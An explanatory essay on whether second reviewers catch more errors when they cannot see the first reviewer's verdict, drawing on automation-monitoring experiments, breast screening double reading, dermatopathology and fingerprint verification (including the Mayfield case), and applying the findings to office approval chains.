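Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Participants always did two of the three tasks alone. The third task was to monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and decided what to do. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's combined performance would count. Neither would learn what the other had found, so this was a blind parallel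 review.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses, while people who thought they had a partner checked 85. The gap grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and those who thought they had a partner checked slightly less. Those who thought they had a partner reported no less motivation than the others.

The pairs checked 125 diagnoses, compared with 112 for people working alone, a difference too small to rule out chance. If both members had worked as hard as people working alone and had chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137. Because their members loafed, the pairs lost about half of the gain that a second person could have brought.

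Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) followed this up with two experiments in which the automatic system sometimes failed. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than individuals.

Cymek also mentions two earlier aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone did. Those studies didn't measure effort, so they can't show whether loafing was the reason.

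McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine quantitative studies from outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. Two studies were on aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine. However, pairs clearly did better than one person in Cymek's mammogram experiments and in Cymek and Manzey's experiments.

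Part of the explanation may be how much one person can do alone. In the monitoring task, one diligent person could check nearly everything, and Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who know this feel free to leave some of the work to their partner. In the mammogram task, people working alone missed about 60% of the targets, which left plenty for someone else to find. Other research suggests that people also loaf less on difficult tasks. Checking that every reference in a paper exists is closer to the monitoring task, since one patient person could check all sixty. Judging whether the paper's argument holds up is harder, and two readers may notice different problems.

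Larger groups of checkers could be less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who studied security forces at nuclear sites. If each additional person makes every individual about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The 15% is an assumption, but the calculation gives offices a reason to be cautious about adding another signature after every mistake.

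### What individual feedback changed

The 2018 experiments also included pairs whose members were told to expect feedback on their individual performance after the session. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures each, and as pairs they did better than individuals. Both kinds of pairs did the same work, so the prospect of individual feedback was enough to restore the benefit of the second person.

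Feedback can't be the only factor, because the instructions in Cymek's blind mammogram experiment also said that only the joint result would count, and nobody loafed. Having several tasks isn't enough to cause loafing either, because participants in Cymek and Manzey's blind experiment had several and kept up their effort. In the monitoring experiments, unlike these two, partners worked at the same time and supervised a system that was usually right. These experiments show that working in parallel doesn't prevent loafing. They don't show that it causes loafing, because none of them changed the timing while keeping the task the same.

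One more comparison does favour keeping the two checks separate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively. This is only indirect evidence for hiding verdicts, because collaboration can involve much more than seeing a colleague's verdict. Participants were also more accurate when they had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to analyse and combine information. Interruptions made no detectable difference.

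To give reviewers individual feedback, an office has to know what each of them found. Blind review makes this fairly easy. If the team leader and the director each hand in a list of faults before seeing the other's, someone can compare the lists and tell each of them what they missed. In an open review, if the director adds nothing, the record doesn't show whether they checked all sixty references or none.

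Comparing the two reviewers' lists won't reveal faults that both missed. The experimenters had an answer key, which an office usually lacks, though planting false references would provide a partial one. Otherwise the office has to wait for readers to find errors after publication, then trace each one back to the people who approved the paper.

Participants in the 2018 experiments only had to expect feedback, and they worked for a single session. Reviewers who hear for months that someone will assess their individual work may stop believing it if they never see an assessment.

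## Second readings in breast screening and pathology

Cymek's volunteers searched for letters in simulated mammograms. In Britain, radiologists and other trained readers examine about two million real mammograms a year, and nearly every one is read by two people. Screening programmes also learn about many of the cancers that both readers missed, because some women develop symptoms before their next appointment. Researchers therefore have something close to a record of the correct answers, which an office lacks.

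### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, two people each examine a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests (an alarm) or clear her (an approval). If they disagree, English centres have a third reader or a group arbitrate. The programme in the southern Netherlands has instead recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall.

Researchers judge a programme mainly by three numbers. The recall rate is the share of screened women who are called back for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening finds. Cancers that come to light between appointments, called interval cancers, count as misses. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

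In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) used records of 805,206 women at 33 English centres to measure what the second reader adds. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, about 9%, or one extra cancer for roughly every 1,280 women. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but after arbitration the centres recalled 4.08%.

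The second reading and arbitration together found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first readers did, as expected from the arbitration calculation in the first section. This comparison assumes that first readers would have read the same way without a second reader.

Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also recalls more women. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in which the second reader worked blind. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about seven and a half recalls for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than five per cancer for the first reader.

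The extra cancers also tended to be of lower grade in both countries, and smaller in England. Some might never have harmed the woman, so a count of extra cancers can overstate the benefit. Similarly, the extra errors a director finds might include more minor ones, such as misplaced commas, than serious ones, such as false references.

The Dutch figures also give an estimate of the conditional detection rate. First readers found 616 of the 866 cancers known after two years, or 71%. Second readers found 82 of the remaining 250, or 33%. These rates are almost the same as the 70% and 35% in the opening example, where assuming high dependence produced the drop. But the Dutch second readers couldn't see the first verdict, so they can't have been copying it.

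The explanation is partly that some cancers are hard for everyone to see, and partly that many interval cancers weren't visible at all when the women were screened. Reviews of earlier mammograms suggest that 20 to 25% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight. If a quarter of interval cancers are counted as misses, the first readers found about 83% of the visible cancers, and the second readers found about 64% of the visible cancers the first readers missed. A low conditional detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a second reviewer is deferring to the first.

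Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, give an even lower figure because they also counted cancers found at the next screening round. They studied 401,682 English women whose second reader worked blind. First readers had cleared 3,343 women who were later found to have cancer, and second readers recalled 418 (13%) of them. Some of those cancers may not have existed at the first appointment.

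Blind readers also raise many of the same false alarms. Among women with no cancer diagnosis, Quinn and colleagues' second readers recalled about 4% overall, but 53% of those whom the first reader had recalled. Presumably the same harmless features looked suspicious to both readers. Similarly, if a team leader and a director separately query the same reference, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is false than two independent objections would be.

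### Blind and open second readings in England

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and open second readings for 1,119,191 women who attended 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The second reader worked blind for 34% of the women, with the computer system showing "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

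The blinding relied on a setting that both readers could change. The first reader chose whether to hide their opinion, and the second could reverse that choice. A determined second reader could also find the opinion in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues thought this would be rare because readers had so many cases to read.

They then estimated how often the second reader would recall a woman of average age at her first screening:

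| First reader's verdict | Second reader recalls when blind | Second reader recalls when open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Clearance | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers were about five percentage points more likely to agree with a first reader's recall when they could see it. Seeing a clearance did not make them less likely to object to it.

This result is evidence against the usual worry about open review, that an approval makes the next person miss faults, but recall rates alone can't rule it out. Most women whom only the second reader wants to recall don't have cancer, so second readers could miss more cancers without changing the recall rate much.

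Cooper and colleagues' counts allow a more direct check of the theory that visible approvals make people miss things. Among women whom the first reader had cleared, the second reading and arbitration led to the detection of about 8.0 extra cancers per 10,000 women when the second reader was blind and 8.4 when the second reader could see the clearance. The difference is small and runs against the theory.

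One reason may be that a first reader's clearance gives second readers little new information. First readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers expect a clearance even when they can't see the first reader's decision. A recall is much rarer and more informative. About one in six of the women first readers recalled had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred of all women screened. Similarly, in an office where the team leader approves nearly everything, hiding the approvals might change little, because the director would assume them anyway.

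Second readers in England read the mammograms of women the first reader recalled as well as those the first reader cleared. The first reading therefore doesn't remove cancers from the second reader's caseload the way earlier inspection removed faults in the factory example.

In England, a woman is usually recalled without arbitration if both readers want a recall, although some centres arbitrate those cases too. A second reader who copies the first reader's decision to recall can therefore keep a case from going to arbitration. At the rates in the table, second readers would disagree with 302 of every 1,000 first-reader recalls when blind and 253 when open, so open reading would send about 49 fewer cases to arbitration. In Quinn and colleagues' data, arbitration seems to have led to a recall in about a quarter of disagreements. If these 49 cases went to arbitration and the same proportion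 were recalled, about 37 of the women would avoid further tests.

The final results fit this explanation. Centres recalled 3.96% of women after blind second readings and 4.16% after open ones, a difference of 20 women in every 10,000. The positive predictive value was 22.1% for blind readings and 20.6% for open ones. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was nearly the same, at 82.4% for blind readings and 82.6% for open ones. Blinding therefore appeared to reduce unnecessary tests without clearly changing the number of cancers found.

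### Differences between the English centres

Women and readers were not randomly assigned to blind or open second reading. Of the 43 centres, 14 used blind second reading, 23 used open, and only six used a substantial mix of both. Centres that used blinding might have had more experienced readers or served a different population of women.

First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blind to their verdict and 5.35% when the second reader could see it. They can't have been copying the second reader, who hadn't given a verdict yet. Whatever caused this difference could also account for more than half of the gap in recall among second readers, which was 0.45 percentage points compared with 0.26 among first readers.

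The centres may have been different. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers might act differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision, as Cymek's first inspectors may have done. The English records don't measure how carefully anyone looked, so they can't show whether this happened.

Cooper and colleagues adjusted for differences between centres, readers and women's ages. They also repeated the analysis at the six mixed centres, which had screened 179,573 women. The odds of a recall at these centres were about 12% lower with blind reading, close to the 13% in the main analysis. Since the same centres supplied both kinds of reading, differences between centres can't easily explain all of the effect. But readers there chose when to work blind, and they might have chosen differently for different batches.

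The evidence that second readers copy a first reader's decision to recall is stronger than the evidence that blind reading improves outcomes. If some centres generally recalled fewer women, their second readers' decisions should differ whether or not the first reader had recalled the woman, but the gap appeared only after a recall. Cooper and colleagues recommend blind second reading for centres that use arbitration.

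### Why the Dutch result was different

Hiding the first reader's report was often too much trouble with film mammograms. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an earlier Dutch study, describes second readers who tried not to look at the first reader's opinion before forming their own. Digital systems made proper blinding practical.

In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015) ran a better-controlled comparison than the English one. From July 2009 to July 2011, a screening programme in the southern Netherlands alternated monthly between blind and open second reading. It read 87,487 mammograms, about half under each arrangement. Differences between centres are a much smaller problem here because the same programme used both arrangements.

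Sensitivity was 83.1% in the blind months and 75.5% in the open months, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Interval cancers were lower with blind reading, at 1.5 per 1,000 women compared with 2.1. But blind reading raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%, and false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, found that blind reading also led to more needle biopsies.

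The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. This meant the second reader could change the outcome only for women the first reader had cleared, and copying the first reader's decision to recall did no harm.

Unless first readers in the Dutch study changed their behaviour from month to month, the extra recalls in the blind months must have come from second readers, who recommended recall more often for cases the first reader had cleared when they couldn't see that decision. This suggests that earlier approvals influenced second readers, an effect the English study didn't find.

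The difference in rules might explain this. An English second reader who disagrees with a clearance only starts an arbitration, while a Dutch one sends the woman for tests without anyone else's agreement. Some people may be more reluctant to overrule a colleague than to ask for a third opinion. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two programmes differed in other ways, including how many women they recalled.

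Members of the Dutch team later estimated the effect arbitration would have had by having a third reader review the disagreements and decide whether to recall each woman. The table shows their estimates, as Cooper and colleagues report them, beside the results from actual screening.

| Programme and rule for disagreements | Second reading | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Sensitivity |
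|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, recall all | Blind | 3.3% | 22% | 83.1% |
| Netherlands, recall all | Open | 2.9% | 23% | 75.5% |
| Netherlands, estimated arbitration | Blind | 2.2% | 31.2% | 76% |
| Netherlands, estimated arbitration | Open | 2.3% | 27.5% | 72.7% |
| England, arbitration | Blind | 3.96% | 22.1% | 82.4% |
| England, arbitration | Open | 4.16% | 20.6% | 82.6% |

Blind reading increases recalls when every disagreement leads to a recall. With arbitration, it slightly reduces them, because a third person can reject the additional alarms and review those that a second reader who saw the first result would have copied. The Dutch estimates still show somewhat higher sensitivity with blind reading under arbitration, but the difference could be due to chance.

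In the Dutch estimates, arbitration after blind readings would have avoided a third of the recalls but lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points, because the third reader dismissed some real cancers. The arbitrators decided afterwards, with no patient waiting for the result, so they may have been more or less cautious than in practice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a study led by Nuala Healy in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection, so the loss of sensitivity isn't inevitable.

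Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, a review for policymakers, sort studies by the exact version of double reading they used. The exact version matters for approval chains too. Suppose a team leader and then a director review each paper, and the office returns it to its authors if either objects. Hiding the team leader's verdict may help the director find more faults, but it may also lead to more needless queries. If a third person settles disagreements, hiding the verdict could instead help by giving the team leader's mistaken queries a proper second look.

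### When the second reader can choose to look

In Scotland, second readers start out blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined whether readers' experience affected their agreement, using 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people at one Scottish service between 2015 and 2020.

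Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. Four of the readers also had significantly different levels of agreement with the same partners depending on whether they read first or second, which shouldn't happen if agreement depended only on the two readers' skills.

The records didn't show who had looked at the first opinion, so de Vries and colleagues had to infer the influence from this pattern. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Quinn and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable for screening because it depends heavily on how common recalls are, and pairs in the Scottish study recalled from 1.4% to 7.9% of women. That problem doesn't easily explain why the same two people agreed more when they read in one order than in the other.

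More agreement had no detectable effect on recall rates or cancer detection, but it reduced the arbitrators' work. The study was too small to count each pair's interval cancers, and its estimates for pairs who had read few cases varied widely, so it does not establish whether the agreement led to missed cancers.

De Vries and colleagues suggest open second reading as a way for new readers to learn from experienced colleagues, much as Cymek did for trainee screeners. Deference seems weaker when the second reviewer is more senior, as in an office that sends papers from a team leader to a director. Hiding the first verdict would probably matter most for a new official countersigning a director's work.

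Knowing who made the first reading may influence a second reader as much as knowing its result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a 2026 experiment in which second readers always saw the first reader's marks but, for half of the cases, didn't know whether a person or an AI system had made them. Because all the second readers saw the marks, the experiment can't show what effect hiding them would have.

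### Reading the cases in a different order

Another way to make two readings less alike is to give the readers the cases in different orders. Laboratory studies have often found that people detect fewer targets the longer they spend on a task. If two readers work through the same batch in the same order, both may be tired when they reach the last cases. If one starts from the other end, at least one of them should be fresh for each case.

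The possible gain from having two readers work through a batch in opposite orders is small. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half they read and 40% in the second, and their misses are otherwise independent. If they read in the same order, the pair misses 4% in the first half and 16% in the second, or 10% overall. If they read in opposite orders, the pair misses 8% throughout. Even with this large drop in attention, opposite orders reduce the pair's miss rate by only two percentage points, which is half the square of the difference between the two individual miss rates. If each reader's miss rate rises only from 20% to 30%, the gain is half a percentage point.

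Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested the idea in a randomised trial called CO-OPS, which also supplied the records for the English studies above. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. For each batch of typically about 35 women, software assigned the two readers either the same order or opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so that readers could not tell from their own order which group a batch belonged to.

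The order made no difference:

| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Disagreements between readers | 3.43% | 3.48% |

This is a convincing negative result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped to find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, and the trial was large enough that its result makes a gain of that size unlikely. Readers didn't follow the assigned order for about 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, but that is too few to hide a large effect.

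Open reading doesn't explain the result either. At 16 centres, second readers could not see the first reader's decision. Detection there was again 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order.

The more likely explanation is that there was no drop in detection to correct. Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. Their recall rate fell from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% by the fortieth case, but mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the readers were experienced specialists, so the result may not apply to a tired official far into a long policy paper.

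For such a paper, the director could start with reference 60 while the team leader starts with reference 1. This would take almost no extra effort, though some readers in the trial found reverse order awkward because they had to reverse the paperwork too. It would help only if people check the later references less carefully than the earlier ones.

The trial changed the order of the cases, not the order of the readers. Swapping who reviews first is a different remedy. The Scottish results suggest that it can change how often two people agree, but they don't show that it changes how many faults the pair finds.

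### Earlier diagnoses of skin biopsies

The screening studies compared groups of readers doing their ordinary work, so researchers usually couldn't tell what a particular reader would have decided without the earlier verdict. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) found a way to determine this for dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease by examining tissue under a microscope.

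In a randomised trial, 149 dermatopathologists each examined slides from 18 skin biopsies and placed each case in one of five classes, from harmless growths to the more advanced invasive melanomas. At least 12 months later, they examined the same slides again. For a random selection of cases, they also saw a real diagnosis by another qualified dermatopathologist, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own first diagnosis. For the other cases, they read that no earlier diagnosis was available.

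The comparison cases are important because doctors sometimes change their minds on a second look without any outside influence. Elmore and colleagues used them to measure how much more often participants moved toward the other doctor's diagnosis than they would have anyway.

Participants were 52% more likely to give a more severe diagnosis after seeing a more severe one (95% confidence interval 34% to 73%), and 38% more likely to give a less severe diagnosis after seeing a less severe one (95% confidence interval 19% to 59%). These are relative increases, so if 20 out of 100 diagnoses would have become more severe on a second look anyway, about 30 would after the reader saw a more severe diagnosis.

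In this trial, unlike in the English screening records, earlier diagnoses influenced participants in both directions. The two intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't establish that a more severe diagnosis has more influence than a less severe one. A less severe diagnosis can reassure the next doctor much as an approval does, though it is more specific than a clearance that nearly every woman receives. Participants also saw it only in cases where they had previously thought the disease was worse. Anchoring on approvals may therefore be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous and the reviewer would otherwise have had doubts.

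Most participants said they liked to have the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion. Some had said before the trial that such diagnoses didn't influence them at all, but their answers shifted in much the same way as everyone else's. An office therefore can't rely on reviewers' own claims that a colleague's verdict doesn't influence them.

The earlier diagnoses also led some participants away from a correct answer. That doesn't prove that seeing a colleague's diagnosis makes doctors less accurate overall, because the trial showed participants only diagnoses that conflicted with their own. In ordinary practice, many earlier diagnoses would match the one the second doctor would have made alone. A correct earlier diagnosis could also lead a mistaken doctor towards the right answer.

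Participants also knew they were in a study. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* mentions that doctors may be less influenced in a test than in practice, so the real effect could be larger. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes Elmore and colleagues' advice to hide the first opinion if the goal is an independent diagnosis. A doctor could still read the first opinion after recording their own, and then explain any change.

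The reviewers' training also matters. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of 240 skin lesions, found the fewest misclassifications when every lesion received a second opinion and all the reviewers had specialist training in skin pathology. However, none of the strategies did much to reduce disagreement over early melanomas, including thin invasive ones.

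## Verification of fingerprint identifications

Dermatopathologists tend to move towards an earlier diagnosis when they see one. A fingerprint examiner who checks a colleague's work also usually knows the colleague's conclusion. Even an examiner who isn't told could often guess it, because laboratories may ask for a second examination only when the first has produced a match. In 2004 a false match passed this kind of check at the FBI, and an American lawyer spent two weeks in custody over a bombing in Spain that he had nothing to do with.

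### The four steps

Examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the latent print (the mark from the crime scene) is clear enough to use and notes features such as places where a ridge ends or splits in two. The examiner then compares it with a known person's print. In the evaluation, the examiner concludes that the same finger made both prints (an identification), that different fingers made them (an exclusion), or that the result is inconclusive. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion.

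*Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), a laboratory's written procedure, defines verification as agreement with the first examiner's conclusion after independently repeating the first three steps. Under this definition, a second examiner who repeats the steps and disagrees has not performed a verification, even though the second examiner is there in large part to catch wrong conclusions.

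### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The fullest account of what followed is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

Its chapter *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* begins with Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, who searched a database covering more than 47 million people. The computer listed up to 20 candidates, and Green concluded that the fourth was the source. The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager. Following normal practice, Green didn't compare the remaining candidates.

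FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew that Green had found a match, and on 19 March he agreed. Wieners examined the print less thoroughly and also agreed, although the upper left part had worried him from the start because it matched nothing on Mayfield's finger. Green attributed that part to a separate touch.

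Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. Both said they had too little time to finish the comparison, and one may have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing. Neither gave a formal opinion, so the only formal opinions were the two in favour of the identification.

The Spanish police did their own comparison of the prints and reported a negative result on 13 April. Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's reasoning. Three Spanish teams then looked again and still found differences they couldn't reconcile. On 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness.

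Mayfield's lawyers chose an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, from three names recommended by the FBI laboratory, and he formally served as the court's expert. On 19 May he testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spain told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI later withdrew its identification and apologised.

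### Why four examiners agreed

The report's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributes much of the error to an unusual resemblance between Mayfield's print and Daoud's. As many as ten features of Mayfield's print had counterparts in similar positions on Daoud's. A search of millions of prints is designed to find the most similar ones, so it is also good at finding the innocent people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. A second examiner would have seen the same resemblance, so blind verification might have missed the error too.

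The FBI examiners also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. They marked five features in the latent print that corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. None of the five were among the seven features Green had marked for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print.

A panel of seven experts, asked by the FBI to explain the error, had already concluded that knowing Green's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations, and it recommended blind verification. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, however, didn't find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. It reasoned that Massey didn't depend on Green for work or promotion and had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. It also noted that Moses, who was under no pressure to support FBI colleagues, had reached the same conclusion as Massey. Its evidence was limited, though,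 because Massey declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning.

Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he evidently knew what the FBI had concluded. He later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Even an outsider free of office pressure can be influenced by an earlier verdict. Wieners, who wasn't acting as the formal verifier, admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him when he looked at the print.

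On the other hand, the Spanish police knew what the FBI had concluded and still rejected it, even after Wieners went to Madrid to defend it. An open review therefore corrected the mistake that the FBI's own open review had missed.

The investigators still doubted that FBI verification was screening out many errors. Every FBI examiner they interviewed said verifiers almost never refused to confirm an identification. Wieners's unit had made thousands of identifications since he took charge in 2001, and he had never had to settle a dispute. That could mean first examiners were very careful, or that second examiners weren't checking much. The number of refusals alone isn't enough to tell which, because even a perfect verifier would rarely refuse if false matches were rare enough.

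Refusing to verify an identification was also awkward because the refusal went to a supervisor as a dispute, which might end in a finding that one of the two examiners had made an error. The investigators suggested giving the prints to new examiners, who would start from the beginning.

### What happens when verifiers know the answer

In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) compared verifiers who had different amounts of information about an earlier conclusion. They gave 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students the same six pairs of prints, three matching and three not.

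Fifteen of the specialists saw only the prints. Twelve others also received a worksheet of conclusions, supposedly written by a trained examiner. The remaining 16 received a worksheet supposedly written by an internationally recognised expert, along with a copy of his official report. The researchers divided the students into three groups in the same way.

The earlier conclusions influenced both specialists and students, but influenced the students more. Students made 46 errors and specialists made four. There were twice as many students, which explains only a small part of the difference.

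The specialists who had seen earlier conclusions became more reluctant to declare an identification, the opposite of what the Mayfield case might suggest. According to *A biased opinion*, a later study of bias in fingerprint matching, they gave inconclusive answers much more often when the earlier examiner had done so. An inconclusive answer wouldn't have sent Mayfield to jail, but it can still do harm if it keeps police from using a good print that would have identified a culprit.

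This is good evidence that earlier verdicts influence specialists, but it doesn't show that verifiers in real cases become more cautious. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that examiners in error-rate studies know that researchers will compare their answers with the truth. They may therefore be especially careful to avoid a false match, the error that embarrassed the profession in 2004.

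Langenburg also ran a small pilot study with six experts, which *A biased opinion* summarises. The verifiers knew both the original decision and who had made it. They caught all nine false matches but repeated all six false exclusions. So open verifiers may be quite good at catching false matches, the mistake the FBI made, and poor at catching false exclusions, though six experts are too few to be confident of either.

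Blind verifiers would probably catch more false exclusions. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimated that a second examiner working independently would contradict 81% of them. At that rate, blind verifiers would have caught about five of the six false exclusions in Langenburg's pilot, though the comparison is rough because the prints were different.

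Even the blind examiners' errors weren't fully independent. Examiners in that study wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching prints on their first test, but a second examiner would repeat someone else's false exclusion 19% of the time. Examiners were more likely to repeat their own false exclusions, and did so about 30% of the time when they saw the prints again months later. A few examiners made a disproportionate share of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be less prone to them than the one who had made the error.

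False matches seem to be rarer and easier for another examiner to catch. In *Latent Print Examiner Accuracy During Comparison Training*, people with more than a year's experience made 5,861 identifications, including two false matches and 59 clerical errors. Sixteen independent reviewers later checked these mistaken identifications and confirmed none. But most of the errors were clerical, and two false matches are too few to show much about how reviewers would handle a lookalike as close as Mayfield's.

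One of the best-known experiments used the Madrid case. *A biased opinion* describes how Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had earlier judged to be a match in real casework. This time the experts believed that they were looking at the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Four changed their decision, three to inconclusive and one to an exclusion.

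The experts thought this was ordinary work, which makes the experiment more realistic than most. But each expert examined only one pair of prints, with no comparison cases like those in the dermatopathology trial, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without the story. They were also told that the match was a notorious error, which is much stronger information than a colleague's signature.

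An earlier verdict can also affect a reviewer's confidence without changing their decision. Huet (2017), in *Can knowledge of another person's decision bias fingerprint examinations?*, left a sheet in the experiment room with a false decision, supposedly by a previous participant. The sheet had no significant effect on whether participants declared a match, but those who saw it and agreed with the decision on it were more confident in their answers. A court that hears from two confident examiners might therefore think the evidence is stronger than it is. A minister could make the same mistake with a paper that two officials have firmly endorsed.

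### How a hidden verdict leaks out

A second examiner can infer the first examiner's conclusion even when the laboratory removes that conclusion and the first examiner's name and notes. According to Huet, laboratories usually send prints to a second examiner only if the first has declared a match, so anyone asked to verify them knows the first result. A director who receives only approved papers likewise knows that earlier reviewers approved them.

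The FBI's review of its own work after the Mayfield error may not have been fully blind. According to the report's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, new examiners re-examined 16 identifications made from digital images, without knowing the original conclusions, and confirmed all of them. But the review covered only identifications, so any examiner who knew that could have guessed the original conclusions.

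The usual way to keep verifiers from assuming there is a match to find is to include prints that don't match. Teams reviewing the FBI laboratory proposed one blind verification in each case report, with decoy prints in the package. Up to 10% of these packages would contain difficult non-matches and no identification.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but warned that verifiers could tell which package might be a test, because the blind package would come first in each case and look different from the others. They would then have reason to work harder on that package than on the rest. The investigators recommended hiding non-matches in a small share of all verifications instead, and wanted someone other than the first examiner to choose them.

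Decoys also make non-matches less rare, as planted faults do with defects in a factory. They help to quickly catch a verifier who approves everything without looking. If one package in ten is a decoy, such a verifier has an 88% chance of approving at least one decoy among 20 packages.

Decoys have to be hard enough to require a proper examination. One of the investigators' consultants worried that close non-matches are rare and so difficult to collect. Rejected candidates from database searches might be a good source, since these searches return prints that resemble the latent print.

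A more thorough fix is to send every conclusion for verification, including exclusions and inconclusive results. The request then doesn't reveal what the first examiner concluded, and verifiers can also catch false exclusions. But this takes much more work. If a laboratory makes 100 identifications and reaches 300 other conclusions, sending everything requires 400 verifications, while making one package in ten a decoy requires about 111.

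### Blind verification in real casework

*A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes a six-month trial in which examiners at the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory blindly verified every comparison conclusion in live cases.

In the trial, the verifier received only the latent print and the known prints that the first examiner had compared with it. The laboratory withheld the first examiner's notes and conclusion, whether a known print came from a database search, and whether it belonged to someone such as the victim. The verifier could still ask about things that affect how a print looks, such as the surface it was on. Afterwards the two examiners compared their conclusions and resolved any differences under the laboratory's normal procedure. The trial measured how often they disagreed and how long verification took.

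Seven years later, in September 2025, a US forensic science standards body called OSAC approved a request for research on blind verification. In *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), OSAC's fingerprint specialists call it unclear whether blind verification is more accurate than open verification. They describe it as costly and knew of no complete, well-designed published study of its costs and benefits. OSAC's documents already recommend blind verification in several circumstances, without supporting data.

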